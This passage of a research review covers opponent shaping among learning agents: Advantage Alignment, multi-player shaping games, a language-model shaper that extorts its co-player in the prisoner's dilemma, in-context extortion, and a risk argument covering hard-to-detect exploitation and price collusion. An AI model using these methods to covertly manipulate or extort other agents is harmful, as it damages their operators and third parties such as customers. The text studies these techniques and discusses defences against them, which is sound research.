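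M-FOS can also use past play as its meta-state. There are (|S||A|)^(nh) possible records of *h* steps. Matching pennies has one state, two actions and two players, which gives 4^h records. The bound grows with the square of this number, 16^h, so each extra remembered step multiplies it by 16, and going from two steps to ten multiplies it by more than four billion.

Fung and colleagues tested this with records of two, three and four steps and found growth consistent with the prediction. The test was very small, with three random seeds per setting and one round of matching pennies per episode. The agent chose heads or tails directly instead of choosing a whole policy. Even for this game, the version that takes the players' policies as input needed a table too large to fit in memory.

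The result is an upper bound. It shows that this much experience is enough for R-FOS, but not that every shaping algorithm needs as much. There is good reason to think some need less, because a neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, whereas R-max learns about each table entry separately. Shaper learned to play 128-step episodes on a grid, where a table of every possible record would be impractically large. The bound is more useful for explaining why tables don't scale than for estimating how much experience Shaper or M-FOS will need.

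### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper approach that needs neither LOLA's second-order derivatives nor an outer loop over whole trials. It changes one quantity in ordinary PPO, the *advantage*. An agent's advantage *A*_t measures how much better its expected return is after the moves at step *t* than it was on average in that situation. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. For agent 1 playing against agent 2, Advantage Alignment replaces *A*¹_t with

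$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets shows how well the episode has gone for agent 1 so far, with recent steps counting most. *A*²_t shows whether the current step is good for agent 2, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The signs of the two factors determine its effect:

| | Step is good for agent 2 | Step is bad for agent 2 |
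|---|---|---|
| **Play has gone well for agent 1** | action becomes more likely | action becomes less likely |
| **Play has gone badly for agent 1** | action becomes less likely | action becomes more likely |

For example, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2, and βγ is 1. If the sum so far is +1, the new advantage is −1 + 2 = 1, and agent 1 learns to cooperate in that situation. If the sum is −1, the new advantage is −1 − 2 = −3, and agent 1 learns to defect.

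The formula rests on the assumption that agent 2 tends to choose actions that are valuable to it. If agent 2 helps agent 1, agent 1 can make helping more valuable by treating agent 2 well afterwards, and agent 2 will then learn to help more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting policy closely resembles tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the policies are parameterised, LOLA's extra term is also a sum of products of the two agents' advantages.

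To make this saving, agent 1 must estimate agent 2's advantages, which requires knowing agent 2's rewards. In a negotiation game where players normally know only their own valuations, Duque and colleagues made everyone's valuations public so that the comparison with PPO would be fair. The extra term also vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Duque and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but it also means that the term doesn't help two agents escape permanent defection.

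Advantage Alignment has been applied to larger problems than Shaper. In Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the players overharvest them, its best agent scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. That agent was the best of ten training runs, in line with the Melting Pot contest's rules. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes using Advantage Alignment to train language models.

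In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied the method to InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. With the default settings, they found hardly any conflict between private and collective interests, and even extreme incentives to invest responsibly barely changed the outcome. They therefore made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective, which created a dilemma.

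In this altered version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO and reduced climate risk to the simulation's minimum, with less spending on mitigation. It also beat PPO agents trained to maximise the sum of all agents' rewards, which failed to find good policies with more than two companies and two investors.

These agents all learned by the same method, with one set of parameters shared by the companies and another by the investors, so the experiment doesn't show that a single company could shape independent rivals. Duque and colleagues also attribute part of the success to a temporary error in the agents' estimates. Early in training, agents improve faster than their predictions of future reward do, so their past advantages are positive on average. This makes the bracketed sum positive too, so the extra term favours whatever benefits the other agents. During this phase,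 Advantage Alignment works partly by giving each agent a stake in the others' rewards, which can produce cooperation even if no agent influences how the others learn.

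## Cooperation, exploitation and risk among learning agents

A self-interested shaper maximizes only its own reward, so whether its co-player gains depends on which co-player behavior earns the shaper the most. In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a less valuable hare, which either can catch alone. Both do best by sharing a stag, so a shaper that steers its co-player toward the stag also helps it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper does best by defecting while its co-player cooperates, so it rewards cooperation only as much as it must to induce it.

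### More than two players

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested Shaper and LOLA in groups of three, four and five, with naive learners filling the other places. They used four games:

| Game | What a cooperator does | Cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gives up 1 point so that every other player gets 2 | No threshold |
| Snowdrift | Helps clear a road that everyone uses, splitting a fixed cost with any other shovellers | One |
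| Tragedy of the Commons | Pays 3 points towards a benefit worth 5 to every player | Two of three, three of four, or three of five |
| Stag Hunt | Pays 3 points to join a hunt whose catch everyone shares | More than half |

A single Shaper agent usually raised the group's total reward above what naive learners achieved alone, and it did better than LOLA in most games. (The abstract credits "model-based" methods, but LOLA is the model-based method and Shaper is model-free.) The advantage shrank as Souly and colleagues added players, and in the larger groups neither method reliably beat naive learning. One likely reason is that a shaper makes only one move per round, which affects everyone, so it can't punish one defector without also punishing the players who cooperated.

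As in the two-player games, a higher total doesn't necessarily mean that the co-players gain, and Shaper exploited them in all the three-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, how they fare also depends on the size of the group. Suppose one shaper always defects and everyone else always cooperates. Compared with a group in which everyone defects, the players gain:

| Players | Shaper | Each co-player | Whole group |
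|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | +4 | +1 | +6 |
| 5 | +8 | +5 | +28 |

In a larger group, the co-players can gain even while the shaper exploits them, because they benefit from one another's cooperation. They lose this benefit when there are too many shapers. With four defecting shapers and one cooperating learner, the learner loses a point and the group gains only 7. In the experiments, total reward in the prisoner's dilemma peaked when about a third of the players were shapers and fell when shapers were the majority.

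In Snowdrift, adding shapers kept raising total reward. Only one player has to shovel, and the shapers left that job to a naive learner. Clearing the road lowers total reward by the same amount whoever does it, so total reward is a poor measure of fairness here.

Adding more shapers did not help in Stag Hunt or the Tragedy of the Commons, except in one three-player case where two shapers coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Souly and colleagues trained each group of shapers together and never had them play shapers from other groups. Shapers trained separately would probably coordinate even less well.

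The Tragedy of the Commons can also be harder with four players than with five, because both versions need three cooperators. If each player cooperates at random half the time, at least three cooperate in 5 of 16 possible combinations (31%) with four players and in 16 of 32 (50%) with five. Souly and colleagues point out that learners exploring at random will therefore reach the good outcome more often with five players.

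That helps the group find the good outcome, but it gives no individual a better reason to cooperate. Contributing 3 points benefits you only if it gets the group to the threshold, which requires exactly two of the others to cooperate. Under random play, this happens with probability 3/8 in both versions, so your 3 points return an average of 1.9. A selfish learner that starts from random play and considers one round at a time will drift towards free-riding in either game.

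### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted Shaper's approach to language models. Lu was not involved. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and answered each round with a single token, such as "C" or "D".

The naive learner saw the rules and the last round's moves, and PPO updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of every outcome so far in the trial, which gave it a simple form of context. Its weights changed only after a trial of five episodes. After training, each pair played 100 games. These are the average rewards per round, over five training runs for each shaper experiment and five or ten for each baseline:

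| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Stag Hunt, naive pairs settled on hunting hare in 90% of runs, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The co-player kept its original payoffs and did almost three times as well as it did without a shaper. The same method produced both exploitation and cooperation, depending on the shaper's rewards.

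The ordinary prisoner's dilemma result is more extreme than extortion. In this version, each player gets 1 point for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. An extortioner can earn at most about 3.67, because it must leave its co-player at least the 1 point the co-player could get by defecting. The shaper earned 3.96 because its co-player kept cooperating, even though defecting every round would have earned the co-player ten times as much.

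During training, the shaper quickly cut back its cooperation, held it for a while at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and then slowly reduced it almost to nothing. The co-player may have failed to respond because it had nearly stopped trying defection, and so got little evidence that defecting would earn it more reward.

Two checks on these results are weaker than they look. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner extra information to see whether that alone explained the shaper's success. The learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but its counts reset after each episode, while the shaper's covered the whole trial. They also tried co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shapers still averaged 3.97. However, they trained a new shaper for each co-player, so no shaper faced a learner it had not trained with.

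In matching pennies, they also cut the naive learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because it had been settling into predictable play. The shaper's near-perfect score may be partly due to how slowly its co-player could adapt.

Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They tested one small model, in games with two players and two moves, and the players could not talk. They also left out written reasoning, which tends to help small models less than large ones. A stronger model that reasoned before each move might well notice that it was cooperating with an opponent that always defects.

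### Adaptation without retraining

The co-players discussed so far learned by changing their weights, but language models can also adapt to their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that in-context learning can replace the naive learner's weight updates.

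Their agents were small recurrent networks that could remember a whole 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In half of its training games, an agent played another learning agent. In the other half, it played a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities. It never received a label for its opponent and had to work out from the play whom it was facing. Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in three stages:

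1. **Best response.** An agent trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to steer the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. **Cooperation.** They then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and the weight updates reinforced the change.

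Two further experiments support this explanation. The agents learned to defect when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game whom they were playing, and also when the random strategies were missing from training. In both cases the agents had little reason to adapt during a game, so an extortioner had no adaptation to exploit.

The last stage was less reliable than the first two. Weis and colleagues used their own method, which predicts how the game will continue, and A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With A2C, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection.

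This research matters for deployed language models because developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. The model is then much like the frozen agent, which could be extorted because it adapted within each game. Someone who can query or download the same model can also practise on an exact copy, which the Adversary in "Adversarial Cheap Talk" could not do.

A frozen model also benefits less from the route to cooperation, which requires both agents' weights to keep changing. A model that never updates cannot learn to put pressure on its extortioner, although its developer could train it against extortioners before release. However, any influence on the model ends with the conversation, unless the model keeps a memory of it.

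Weis and colleagues see their results as a "scalable path" to cooperation, since large models already learn in context and train on diverse data. They tested their approach only in the prisoner's dilemma, with networks far smaller than a language model. Their agents learned to look for the selfish best reply because training rewarded them for it. A language model trained on human text might adapt differently, such as by refusing to deal with someone who treats it unfairly.

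### From small games to a risk argument

For shaping to be a practical danger, four things have to be true:

- Deployed agents keep adapting.
- Other parties can affect what they adapt to.
- Someone gains by doing so.
- The influence is hard to notice.

Some businesses already use adaptive software to set prices. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe how such software spread among German petrol stations from 2017. It set prices using information about competitors, among other data. They cite Assad and colleagues, who found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station.

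Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude. It is weaker evidence of shaping, because two algorithms can each learn that cutting prices leads the other to do the same, without either setting prices to influence how the other learns.

There is less evidence for language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe possible models that keep training on their interactions with other agents, but they don't identify one in use. Models already commonly adapt within a conversation, so an attack that relies on in-context adaptation would require fewer conditions to hold.

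Access is easy to get because any agent that takes part in a game, market or negotiation contributes to what the others observe. The language-model shaper needed only its own moves. Practising is harder. An attacker using cheap talk in a financial market, for example, may have no good copy of a competitor's system to practise on.

How much a shaper can gain from exploitation depends on the game and the number of players. It can gain a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma but nothing in Stag Hunt. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the danger is greatest where a few agents meet repeatedly, since one shaper's influence weakens as the group grows. People outside the game can lose even when all the players gain. For example, two sellers who learn to stop undercutting each other are cooperating, but their customers pay higher prices.

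**Detection** is the most uncertain. The exploited language model in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 0.10, although defecting every round would have guaranteed at least 1. Anyone who knew the payoffs and checked the score would notice a problem. Exploitation in Chicken would be much harder to spot. The exploited co-player averaged 1.01, but in every run with two naive learners, one also ended up with about 1 while the other got 3, so the shaped learner would look unlucky to its developer. In real markets, where nobody knows the full payoffs, even large losses could be hard to attribute.

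The argument is therefore fairly strong for small groups of agents that interact often and adapt to one another. Experiments with language models have shown the parts of the mechanism separately in simple games, but these papers don't document one deployed model shaping another.

### How the multi-agent risk report treats shaping

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

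Shaping that leads sellers to keep prices high would count as collusion, but one-sided exploitation is harder to classify. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, mutual defection is a conflict because both players could do better. An outcome of 4 points for the shaper and 0 for its co-player doesn't meet that definition, because any improvement for the co-player would lower the shaper's score. Their report nevertheless discusses coercion and extortion under conflict, so the gap is more in the definition than in what the report covers.

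They discuss opponent shaping only briefly, as a possible remedy. They group it with methods agents use to encourage one another to cooperate, and cite M-FOS, Shaper and *Leading the Pack*. At the time, they saw no "real transfer of these ideas to LLM agents" or to real-world settings. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran their language-model experiments later that year.

Foerster, Khan and Christian Schroeder de Witt, a co-author of M-FOS, contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues, but it does not cite "Adversarial Cheap Talk" or list shaping as a separate risk. Hammond and colleagues cover parts of the risk argument under other headings. They warn that agents adapting to one another can become unstable, and that an agent could secretly poison the data others learn from.

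One of their suggestions for the most important systems is to limit the size and frequency of learning updates. That might prevent runaway feedback, but if only some agents complied, the others could shape them more easily. M-FOS exploited naive learners partly by changing its policy faster than they could respond.

### Benefit, misuse and countermeasures

Schroeder de Witt discussed the risks more fully in a 2022 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation. He argued that M-FOS had shown naive learning and LOLA to be unsafe for real-world use. He compared publishing the method to disclosing a software vulnerability so that developers have time to prepare before someone exploits it, and he was confident that releasing M-FOS would do more good than harm. Lu commented on the essay but doesn't seem to have published his own view on the subject.

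Garcia Segura and colleagues take a similar position in their ethics statement. They expect shaping to help agents coordinate, acknowledge that people could use it to manipulate other agents' learning, and see no immediate risk from experiments in simple games.

Schroeder de Witt suggested several defences. Developers could train their agents against M-FOS, although he worried that the computing cost would favour those with more money. Agents could also learn to detect extortion and then refuse to play, report it to an enforcement body, or punish it by accepting a loss so that the extortioner loses too. Some people punish extortion this way in experiments, but he had not seen it in any of the artificial agents that M-FOS trained against, with the possible exception of other M-FOS agents.

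He also suggested that wider use of M-FOS might be a defence, because M-FOS agents cooperate when they train together. Later results make this less promising. When Khan and colleagues trained Shaper and M-FOS separately and then paired them, they gained little from each other. Souly and colleagues found that when most agents in larger prisoner's dilemmas were shapers, they lowered the total reward by exploiting the few remaining naive learners. Developers who adopted shaping to protect their own agents could therefore leave other developers' agents worse off.
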